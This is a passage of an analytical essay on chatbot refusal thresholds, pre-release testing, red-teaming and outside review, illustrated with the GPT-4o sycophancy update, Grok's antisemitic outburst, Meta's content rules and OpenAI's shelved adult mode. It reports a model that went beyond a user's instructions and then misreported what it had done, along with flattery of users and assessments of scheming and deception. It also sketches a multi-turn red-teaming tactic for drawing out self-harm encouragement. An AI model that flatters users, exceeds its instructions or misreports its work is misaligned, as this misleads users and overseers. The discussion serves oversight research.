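If misses and wrong refusals count equally, the most lenient threshold is best. The original threshold, which catches 95 percent, is worse than having no filter, which would result in 5,000 misses and no wrong refusals. If a miss counts fifty times as much as a wrong refusal, the original threshold is the best of the four, with a weighted total of 32,400. The strictest threshold is still too strict, because it prevents 200 more misses than the original but adds 79,600 wrong refusals.

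A filter should block a request when its chance of being abusive is greater than 1 / (w + 1), where w is the number of wrong refusals that would be as bad as letting one abusive request through. If the two errors are equally bad, the filter should block only requests that are more likely than not to be abusive. If one miss is as bad as fifty wrong refusals, it should block any request with more than about a 2 percent chance of being abusive, so it will rightly stop some requests that are almost certainly harmless.

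The figure of fifty can't be derived from the data, but a choice of threshold implies a range for it. Of these four thresholds, the one that catches 95 percent is best only if a miss is as bad as about 20 to 400 wrong refusals. A company that chose it could be asked to defend that range. A government can also limit wrong refusals directly, as China does when it approves chatbots.

How many wrong refusals a filter should accept to prevent one miss depends on the subject. Anthropic deliberately accepts more wrong blocks in cybersecurity because Fable 5.1 is better at attacking computer systems than earlier models. If a teenager asks for help with suicide, a miss might be as bad as a thousand wrong refusals. In that case, the filter should act even if the chance of harm is only one in a thousand, preferably by offering support instead of a bare refusal. If an adult privately asks for a crude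 joke, a miss may be no worse than a wrong refusal, and the filter should allow the request unless it probably breaks the rules.

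## Checks a company makes before release

After a company decides how strictly its chatbot should refuse requests, it has to test whether the chatbot behaves as intended and then judge whether that behavior is good enough for release. Companies mostly do both themselves, with tests and reviewers they choose.

### Eight steps for a companion chatbot

Bergman and colleagues set out eight steps for researchers deciding whether and how to release a conversational model. The steps also suit commercial products. Suppose a start-up wants to release a companion chatbot for lonely adults, much like the one their paper uses to show how values can conflict.

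The start-up first writes down the intended use and who should benefit from it. If the stated aim is to comfort lonely people, staff can check later whether they are still pursuing it or have begun to design for longer sessions and more subscriptions. They should also ask whether the aim requires a public release. The start-up then describes the audience, including its size, languages and knowledge of AI. Some Arabic speakers, for example, might find it awkward or even rude to say "please" to a close friend, so a companion chatbot with English manners could seem cold to them.

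In the next two steps, staff imagine the chatbot's impact and then try to measure it. They look at what happened with similar products and think about what could go wrong with theirs. One suggestion is to ask how a science fiction author would turn the project into a dystopia. Here, a man might drop his friends because the chatbot is always available and never seems bored with him. But Bergman and colleagues warn against deciding on imagined harms alone, because the comfort the chatbot gives is also part of its impact. To measure the impact, the start-up can have people or programs rate how often the chatbot behaves badly, and try it on a small group that resembles the intended audience. For a companion chatbot, that means testing it with lonely people over several weeks, since an employee with a busy social life is unlikely to become dependent on it.

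The fifth step is to seek a wider range of views, ideally from the beginning. The start-up might consult psychologists, people who have lived alone for years and former users of companion apps. Who it consults can change the result, because groups judge risks differently. White men, for example, often rate risks lower than other people do.

The next step is to set policies on who can use the chatbot and how. The start-up could set a minimum age, cap the number of users, and withdraw access if a new danger appears. It should tell users that they are talking to a machine, who made it, what harm it might do and how to complain. The last step is to collect feedback and improve the model. This is harder with a companion chatbot than with most products, because users may grieve over a change, as some did when Replika's makers removed erotic roleplay.

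The start-up could do all this carefully and still not know whether to launch. Suppose it expects to comfort a million people and seriously harm five. Bergman and colleagues point out that people who add up benefits and people who put individual rights first may disagree about this case, and their framework doesn't settle the disagreement. It also gives no one a veto, so if a psychologist predicts at the fifth step that the chatbot will harm people, the start-up can note the objection and launch anyway. The framework is meant to help people deliberate. Developers do sometimes decide against a release. Google, for example, cited safety as a reason for not releasing Meena, a conversational model it described in 2020.

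### Red-teaming

Most tests check how a chatbot treats ordinary users. In red-teaming, testers try to make it fail. The name comes from military exercises in which a "red" team plays the enemy.

A red-teamer might try to get a companion chatbot to encourage self-harm. A direct request would probably fail, so the tester might pose as someone in despair, ask the chatbot to play an old friend, and lead up to the subject over fifty messages. If this works, the tester records the conversation. The developer then changes the training, the system prompt or the filters, and the tester tries again with different wording to see whether the fix works beyond the original conversation. Programs can also write attacks, and can make many more attempts than people.

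A red team can prove that a failure is possible by finding one example, but finding none doesn't rule the failure out. The results also depend on what the team looks for. Microsoft, for example, stress-tested Tay mainly to make it pleasant to talk to.

Red-teaming takes time, so companies don't use it on every release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as a check for the company's most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a routine update to ChatGPT might not be red-teamed at all.

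### What 1,000 clean conversations prove

To estimate how often a chatbot fails in normal use, a company needs conversations that represent normal use. Suppose testers examine 1,000 of these, chosen at random, and find no failures. The failure rate could be zero, or it could just be low enough for 1,000 conversations to miss. If the chatbot fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 is

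(1 − p)^1000

If the true failure rate were above about 0.3 percent, a clean test result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The company can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 0.3 percent. But at that rate, 10 million conversations would include about 30,000 failures.

A handy approximation is that n clean conversations leave a rate of up to 3/n plausible.

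| Conversations with no failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in 10 million at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 300 |

Whether a 0.3 percent failure rate is good enough depends on the kind of failure. At that rate, 10 million conversations would produce 30,000 failures, which may not matter much if they are clumsy jokes but would be a disaster if they encourage suicide. To be equally confident of no more than ten replies encouraging suicide in 10 million conversations, a company would need to test about 3 million conversations without finding one.

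An overall failure rate can also hide a high rate in a small group. If 2 percent of conversations are with people in crisis, a sample of 1,000 contains only about 20 of them. Even if none of those 20 conversations contains a failure, the group's failure rate could still be 14 percent, so a company that worries about these users should sample their conversations separately.

The calculation assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the highest plausible rate doubles to 0.6 percent. Testers who are not looking for a particular fault will not find it, however many conversations they run.

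Red-team prompts can't replace the random sample, because testers choose them to cause trouble. If 50 out of 1,000 attacks succeed, ordinary users will probably see failures much less than 5 percent of the time, but nobody can tell how much less. If no attack succeeds, the ordinary failure rate could still be above 0.3 percent, because the attacks may be harder than normal use but test for different failures. For example, testers who spend a week trying to extract slurs learn very little about how the chatbot treats a lonely user in the fourth month of use.

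Users will also try things that the testers did not think of, as Lee Luda's did after its pilot, and can share whatever works.

### Staged release

A company can look for rare failures by opening a chatbot to a few users first, then to more. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing a fault that affects one conversation in 10,000. The first 100,000 real conversations should contain about ten examples, which gives the company a chance to fix the fault before millions of people encounter it.

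OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in a plausible style. In February 2019 it announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That lack of evidence doesn't show whether the staged release prevented misuse or was unnecessary.

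GPT-2's stages were models of different sizes, but a chatbot company can instead offer the same model to more people at each stage. Either way, someone has to act on the problems that emerge. Bergman and colleagues think staged release works best when users have plenty of opportunity to give feedback at every stage. It also works better if the company can reverse a release. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded, as Hugging Face found with GPT-4chan.

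### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By OpenAI's own account, the update had been through several checks:

1. Staff ran it on standard sets of questions to test its maths, coding, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experienced staff talked to it at length, in what the company informally calls "vibe checks".
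3. Safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide.
4. In an A/B test, a small number of users received the new version so that OpenAI could compare their ratings and habits with those of other users.

The results were generally good, and users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were concerned more with its tone and style, and their reports did not explicitly mention flattery. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers there were studying emotional reliance. The company launched the update because of users' reactions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

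An A/B test is a poor way to catch flattery because people tend to rate flattering replies highly, as experiments by Cheng and colleagues found. OpenAI had also started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. The update was therefore trained partly on user approval, which the A/B test also measured, and it did well on the test. OpenAI thinks the new signal helped to weaken another that had limited flattery. The problem may have come from combining several changes that had each looked good separately.

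By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Staff changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday they began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to let volunteers try some models early. It also promised to treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. This last promise is the most useful, because the next fault may be one that nobody has thought to measure. But testers sometimes dislike a model for bad reasons, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. A sensible compromise would be to let a tester's doubt delay a launch for a few days while somebody investigates it.

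### Bad rules with proper approval

Testers who judge replies against content rules can't correct the rules. In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Meta document of more than 200 pages that defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document.

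The document allowed chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. It banned hate speech but made an exception that let chatbots write a paragraph arguing that Black people are "dumber than white people". Chatbots could also write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as they added that the claim was untrue.

If a user asked for a picture of the singer Taylor Swift topless and covering herself with her hands, the document's suggested alternative was a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

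Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the passages about children were errors and contradicted the company's policies. But Meta removed them only after Reuters asked about them, and it left unchanged other passages that Reuters had questioned. Several departments had either missed the passages about children or accepted them, and a tester who followed the document would have passed a chatbot that flirted with a child.

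People with a permissive view might defend the paragraph on race on the grounds that an adult had asked for it. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, was puzzled that Meta would allow it, and distinguished between a company letting a user post such material and producing it itself.

Some of Meta's safety staff had objected to its plans for companion chatbots more than a year earlier. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to create chatbots that portrayed minors as romantic companions for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. In March, employees wrote that they had "pushed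 hard" for parental controls but that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had decided against them.

The evidence about Zuckerberg is second-hand, and some of it is in his favour. In February an employee reported that he wanted to block explicit conversations for at least the younger teenagers, and to stop adults using underage characters for romance. Meta accuses the state of cherry-picking. The messages are about companion chatbots, so they don't explain how the passages about children got into the standards. But they suggest that safety staff could only recommend limits and managers could overrule them. In January 2026 Meta withdrew teenagers' access to its companions until it had a new version.

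### A change after release

A company can also review a chatbot properly and then change it. On 8 July 2025, xAI's Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's apology, which blamed an update that was "independent of the underlying language model". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and brought back old instructions on how to interpret users' posts. xAI noticed bad replies the next morning, but the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., 16 hours after it went live.

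xAI then experimented with the instructions to find out which lines were responsible. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes its findings. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and be engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. But a chatbot that matches the tone of whoever is talking, and doesn't mind causing offence, is likely to do badly in a conversation with bigots.

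Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also revised Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the 4 July weekend, so that it would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". That line resembles the first of the three xAI blamed but is not one of them. Czopek thinks Grok's training and the material it draws on probably contributed too.

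It is unclear who, if anyone, reviewed the 7 July update, or whether anyone objected. If xAI's account is right, a review of the model alone would have missed the problem, because the model had not changed. Instructions can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. Anthropic's system prompt made Claude Fable 5.1 much safer in tests, and a bad prompt could presumably make a chatbot much less safe.

xAI's experiments suggest that it could have checked the instructions beforehand, for example by running them on a few hundred recent posts, including hostile ones. It has since removed the old code and published the new system prompt. Publication lets outsiders look for bad instructions, but some of Grok's were already public before the outburst and that did not prevent it.

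### Advisers who could only advise

OpenAI's adult mode for ChatGPT differs from the other cases because the objections came before launch and the product has not appeared. In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on mental health and technology, chief executive Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the council's role is to advise and ask questions, and adds, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

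OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The council had eight members by then, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the members unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make people emotionally dependent on it, and that minors would find ways to access it. With users in mind who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, one member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

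OpenAI's age-estimation system had at one stage mistaken about 12 percent of minors for adults, which supported the advisers' point about minors. About 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so the system could have mistaken some 12 million of them for adults, though not all of them would have looked for erotica. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The company now also relies on detecting under-18s for the separate teenage version that Constantin (2026) describes in *ChatGPT for Teens*.

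The warning about dependence was more speculative, since the product had no users to study. But OpenAI later said it wanted long-term research on emotional attachment before deciding.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) summarises a Financial Times report that models trained on sexual material also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which engineers found hard to filter out. Some employees couldn't see how erotica served the company's mission, and some investors thought it put OpenAI's reputation at risk for a "relatively small upside".

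Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy at OpenAI, lost her job soon after raising concerns about ChatGPT's adult mode. TechRadar's *Sam Altman claims ChatGPT's adult mode will be able to safely relax* reports that OpenAI denied any connection and cited an allegation of discrimination, which she called "absolutely false". Whatever the reason, the timing may have made colleagues with similar doubts less willing to speak up.

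OpenAI postponed the launch of its adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely by the end of the month. Staff had discussed dropping it altogether, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that the mode still had no launch date in September.

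The advisers got the result they wanted, but it is hard to tell how much their warning contributed to it. OpenAI kept working on the mode after the warning, and in early March said other products had higher priority. The Next Web suggests that the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, a more profitable product might have launched despite the same unanimous warning.

### Who could have stopped it

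| Case | Who examined it | Who objected | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Staff and a sample of users | Some expert testers, in vague terms | OpenAI |
| Meta's standards | Legal, policy and engineering staff | Safety staff, about related products | The staff who approved them |
| Grok's instructions | Unclear | Unclear | xAI |
| Adult mode | Staff and outside advisers | All the advisers, some staff and investors | OpenAI |

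None of the people known to have objected to a release appears to have had the power to stop it alone. A company could give a named reviewer that power and require the chief executive to give written reasons for overruling a veto. The reviewer would still depend on the company for a job, but some companies now let in outside assessors, who can at least publish their doubts.

A veto would have been most useful for the ChatGPT update, when the company had to choose between some testers' doubts and users' ratings. It would not have changed Meta's standards if the person holding it had been among those who approved them. Rules like those need a reader who had no part in writing them, preferably someone who works with children. A reviewer can't veto a change they never see, so xAI would also have needed a rule that no change to Grok's instructions goes live until somebody has tested it.

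Tests can stop a launch when a company has a way to measure the problem and takes the result seriously. In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done. Few customers would want those faults. OpenAI would find it harder to withhold a model that flattered or degraded people if its users enjoyed it, but its promise after the April 2025 update commits it to doing so.

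## Review by people outside the company

Employees who object to a launch may risk their jobs, which is one reason to have outsiders examine a chatbot too. In May 2022, Percy Liang, Rob Reich and two colleagues proposed a review board for language models. Liang and Reich condemned the deployment of GPT-4chan a month later.

### A board for releases to researchers

At the time, each developer followed its own release policy. Meta favoured open release, OpenAI let the public use its models only through an interface it controlled, and Google had published papers about its largest models but had not released the models themselves. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* that no developer should set its policy alone. A single careless release could harm many people, and competition gave every developer a reason to hurry. The risks were also unclear,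 so developers would do better to share what they learned than to each rediscover the same harms.

Suppose a sociologist wants to find out how often an unreleased model demeans disabled people. Under the proposal:

1. The developer announces which models it can offer and what research it thinks is most needed.
2. The sociologist submits two or three pages on her aims, the access she needs and how she will handle ethical and security risks.
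3. The board, which includes the developer, discusses her proposal and may put questions to her.
4. The board recommends approving, rejecting or deferring the proposal, and the developer decides.
5. If the developer approves, it gives her the access.

The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society who understand the models or their effects on society. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might achieve little. They hoped shared norms would emerge from many particular decisions, much as case law does.

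The developer could reject the board's advice, but other people would know that it had. Liang and colleagues left it to the board to decide whether to publish reviews and reviewers' names, but recommended openness unless there was a compelling reason for secrecy.

Such a board would have had no authority over the launch of Tay or Lee Luda, because Liang and colleagues used "release" to mean giving researchers access and explicitly excluded trials with users and public launches. The board would also spend much of its time judging the researcher's plan rather than the model. To review a chatbot, it would have to ask the developer for a plan instead.

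Nobody seems to have set up the board. This is not very surprising, since developers would have had to give up time and some control to join, and nothing obliged them to. Some shared norms have been published. Partnership on AI's *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, developed by companies, academics and civil society groups, recommends practices for each type of model and release. Under this guidance, even developers of narrow models should test for harmful outputs before release, and should use reviewers from several disciplines if there is a risk of psychological injury. But developers choose the reviewers and can ignore the guidance.

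### Grants that wait for a review

A board has more influence if people must complete its review to get something they want. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which examined proposals that a university AI institute wanted to fund. The institute released no money until the researchers had completed the review. Universities already have boards that protect people who take part in experiments, but those boards generally don't consider harm to the rest of society.

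Applicants wrote a short statement about the harm their project could do and how they would reduce it. At least two professors from a review panel read each statement, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. It examined 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. Researchers on all six large projects and ten of the small ones had to respond to the panel's concerns, in three cases more than once, and the panel eventually supported all the projects. For 26 of the small projects, it raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned.

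One team wanted to develop sensors that detect stress at work. In its statement, the team recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance, but offered only a general promise to take privacy seriously. When the panel asked for specifics, the team explained how it would protect its own data, but not what could be done about employers' later use of the sensors. The team finally agreed to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they matter, in every paper it published. That might influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer who wanted to spy on staff.

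Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58 percent said it had influenced their project's design. But only four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change, though one of them had made privacy the main research question. Another interviewee called the last round of questions "busy work". Some had applied for the grant partly because they liked the idea of a review, so other researchers might have been less patient. Bernstein and colleagues did not measure whether the projects went on to do less harm.

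The institute kept the final decision. The panel could recommend rejection but never did. Researchers still answered the panel, because ignoring it would have delayed their grants. According to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026), the AI conference NeurIPS went further in 2021, when it conditionally accepted several papers and rejected one on ethical grounds. But a conference reviews research after it is finished, and Bernstein and colleagues wanted researchers to think about harm while they could still change the design.

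### What a company might have to wait for

A company doesn't need a university grant to launch a chatbot. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could make permission to hire staff depend on a review. Managers in a hurry could waive that rule, so it would be better if the pressure to hold a review came from outside the company.

An app store could refuse to list a companion app until outsiders had reviewed it. This would affect Replika, which has thousands of user reviews on Google's store, more than ChatGPT, which people can also open in a browser. The requirement would also let Google delay its rivals' chatbots.

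Insurers could charge more to cover a chatbot that nobody outside the company had examined. But they care about harm that leads to claims, and the woman who got a slur with her cover letter will probably never make one. A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils can insist on a review, while a lonely adult who downloads a companion chatbot can't. Investors' doubts may have helped to stop OpenAI's adult mode, but they would have less reason to object to a profitable product that harmed people without attracting attention.

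An app store therefore looks like the best private substitute for a funder, at least for companion apps. A government that required approval would have more power than an app store, and people who distrust regulators would have more to fear from it.

### Governance, model and application

Reviewers also have to decide what to examine. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, propose audits at three levels.

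| Audit | What the auditor examines | Access the auditor needs | A question it might answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | How the company manages risk and assigns responsibility | Staff, documents and premises | Who approved the content rules? |
| Model | The model's abilities and faults before anyone builds a product on it | The model and its training data | How often does it repeat falsehoods? |
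| Application | Whether a product is lawful, suits its purpose and harms people | Often only the product itself | Does the fitness coach insult its users? |

Mökander and colleagues think auditors should judge toxic language mainly at the application level, because what counts as toxic depends on the culture and the product. Filtering toxic language out of the underlying model for all uses can also suppress text by or about marginalised groups. An auditor who tests only the model can count the graphic torture scenes it writes, but can't tell which were mistakes without knowing whether the reader was a novelist or a child.

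The other audits can still catch some objectionable outputs early. A governance auditor who read Meta's content standards would have found that they allowed chatbots to flirt with children, without having to test one. A model audit would be enough to condemn a general-purpose assistant that answered ordinary questions with slurs, since hardly any product needs that. The auditors should also share results. If a model is easily prompted to produce objectionable outputs, whoever audits a product built on it should check that the product's filters can block them.

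Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers but use application audits more selectively. This leaves a gap, because objectionable outputs are easiest to judge at the application level. If there are too few auditors for every product, companion apps and products for children should come first. Auditors should also return after launch, or use programs that raise an alarm when outputs cross a set limit, because a single audit before launch would have missed the later change to Grok's instructions.

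Outside reviewers can run some tests with access to the product alone, but they can't learn how it affects people over time that way. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that outsiders can study much of what a social network shows its users, but only the user and the company can see a private chat. Auditors can pose as a lonely user for an afternoon, but to learn how the chatbot responds to a real one after four months, they need the company's records or conversations that users donate.

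### Outside assessors in late 2026

Outsiders now work inside two leading companies, but they look mainly for severe risks. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets conditions for independence, including that evaluators should own no shares in the company. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that METR can publish its conclusions and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

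OpenAI followed in November with assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the subjects as the models' alignment (roughly, whether they pursue the goals their developers intended), the company's safeguards and its monitoring. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six staff have four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its team has six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards.

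OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but praises its choice of assessors and notes that the company let them in voluntarily.

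Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until a month later. It is unclear whether the auditors will consider offensive content.

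Apollo Research and Transluce have not set out to find slurs or unwanted sexual advances. Transluce's work comes closest, since a companion chatbot that plays on a user's loneliness to keep them talking is manipulating them. OpenAI's safeguards could include filters against abusive text, but the outside tests it arranged for an earlier model, GPT-5, also concentrated on severe risks. The subjects OpenAI lists include autonomy, scheming, deception, laboratory planning and hacking.

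Outside groups that examine objectionable or over-cautious replies, such as Common Sense Media and the Oversight Board, have mostly tested products already public. They can embarrass a company into changing a chatbot, but only after people have started using it.

Severe risks should arguably come first, because an attack with a biological weapon would be far worse than any number of crude jokes, and skilled assessors are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that few outside organisations can test advanced models rigorously and securely, and that those few have no common technical standards. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would create a market for this testing and attract more people to the field. But the shortage is a poor reason to leave out offensive content, since a child psychologist can judge whether a chatbot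 is flirting with a twelve-year-old without knowing how to look for a model that schemes against its developer.

### Who pays the reviewers

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to go easy on it. Mökander and colleagues compare private firms with government agencies, industry bodies, nonprofits and international organisations as possible auditors. Private firms may adapt quickly to new models, but they need to stay on good terms with their customers. A government agency could be more independent and consistent, but it might delay useful products.

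Nonprofits can be too close to a company without taking its money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too friendly with Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic could stop anything it tried to do. METR disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shared a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

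Anthropic's ban on shareholding doesn't rule out reviewers who are friends with its staff, and friendship can influence a reviewer as much as money can. The best defence of allowing such reviewers is that people who understand advanced models well enough to assess them tend to know the people who build them. Excluding everyone with these ties might leave independent reviewers who miss the important faults. That defence is much weaker for objectionable outputs, because a former Replika user or a teacher can review them usefully without having met anyone at the company.

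Companies could also pay for reviews without choosing the reviewers. They might contribute to a common fund, which a separate body would use to pay a panel it appointed for each product. The companies could still press that body to appoint lenient reviewers, but no reviewer would depend on a particular company for their next job.

### Whose judgement

Supporters of outside review often compare chatbots with other products. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders scrutinise AI less rigorously than they do consumer goods, company accounts and food. Belli recommends European food law as an example, because it defines what is safe and the authorities test products against that definition.

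The comparison with food works better for dangerous outputs than for offensive ones. Salmonella makes people ill whatever their opinions, but people disagree sincerely about whether a chatbot should write a racist joke for an adult who asks for one. Reviewers who settle such questions may be imposing their own taste. The safety experts in the DICES study, for example, were much stricter than the public raters.

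Stanford's panel had only professors on it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the communities the research might affect. They argue that people would more easily accept decisions about what is ethical if a varied panel of respected faculty made them. That may reassure other professors, but someone with permissive views could fairly reply that academic distinction doesn't give anyone authority over what adults read in private.

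A chatbot panel should therefore include people who want the product as well as people it might insult. For a companion app, that might mean a contented user, someone who had complained of harassment and a psychologist. They should judge the app against a published standard and record their disagreements, so that readers can tell objections about harm from objections about taste. A second panel should also review the same chatbot. If one panel approved it and the other wanted to block it, the result would depend too much on who reviewed it. Bernstein and colleagues thought different reviewers would probably be similarly concerned, but had not yet tested whether they would raise the same issues.

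### Delay and secrecy

Reviews take time, and companies change their chatbots often. If a company updated its chatbot every two weeks, a review as long as Transluce's pilot would still be unfinished three updates later. Bernstein and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem and estimated that a quick first reading could halve the number of proposals professors had to examine.

Something similar could work for chatbots. A new product, or an existing one offered to a new audience, would get a full review, and a routine update would get a short one unless tests showed a change in behaviour. Repairs should not have to wait for review. It would have been foolish, for example, to make OpenAI consult a panel before it corrected ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

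Secrecy can also make a review less useful to the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and explain which depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

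Companies have less reason to hide evidence about objectionable outputs, since a competitor could learn almost nothing about building a better model from a transcript in which a chatbot propositions a child. Users' privacy is a better reason for secrecy, because conversations with a companion chatbot may be more intimate than medical records. Reviewers could read such conversations on the company's premises, with the users' permission, and publish only the patterns they found. They should also be free to say what they could not examine, as Apollo Research is under its agreement with OpenAI.

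### Advice or a veto

Liang and colleagues would have left the final decision to the developer, and Stanford's panel left it to the funder. Liang and colleagues still expected that discussion would sometimes bring up information that changed a developer's mind, and several Stanford teams changed their plans even though no one had rejected them. But the Stanford researchers were waiting for funding, whereas a company that only has to listen to advice can ignore it and launch immediately.

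Publishing the advice would put more pressure on the company. If OpenAI's advisers had published their objections to its adult mode, the company would have had to answer them openly. Publication works best on companies that care about their reputation. Kilcher himself warned that GPT-4chan was vile when he launched it, and a company that markets its chatbot as shocking might quote a hostile review in its advertisements.

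In interviews, 11 of the 16 Stanford researchers agreed to some extent that the panel should have the power to reject proposals, though five of them wanted it to discuss the problems with researchers first. Others feared it would block research over harms that might never happen, and at least one panel member had wanted to veto several projects. A medical researcher thought a board should have this power only if it also faced consequences when a project it had approved went wrong.

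That condition would make a board careful, perhaps too careful, because people would blame it for approving a harmful chatbot but hardly anyone would notice if it stopped a useful one. For most chatbots, I think a better compromise is to let the board delay the launch for a fixed period and publish its objections. This gives the company time to fix a fault and leaves adults free to use a product that the reviewers merely dislike. The case for a veto is stronger when the product is for children, who can't give the kind of consent that excuses much offensive text.

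A company that grants any of these powers voluntarily can later withdraw it. Belli recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers studying its political advertising, and that in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool outsiders used to monitor its networks. A government would have to put reviewers' powers in law to prevent companies from taking them back.

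## Government approval before release

In China, the law requires a company to satisfy the internet regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public, and officials test the chatbot by entering questions themselves. American and European officials have no comparable power over chatbot outputs, though some have begun to ask for tests or early access.

### China's Interim Measures

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the first binding rules in the world aimed specifically at generative AI. Regulators finalized the draft in about three months and narrowed it after hearing from companies, academics and others. The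 draft also covered services that the public never uses, but the final version excludes them, so it doesn't apply to a university that builds a model for its own research.

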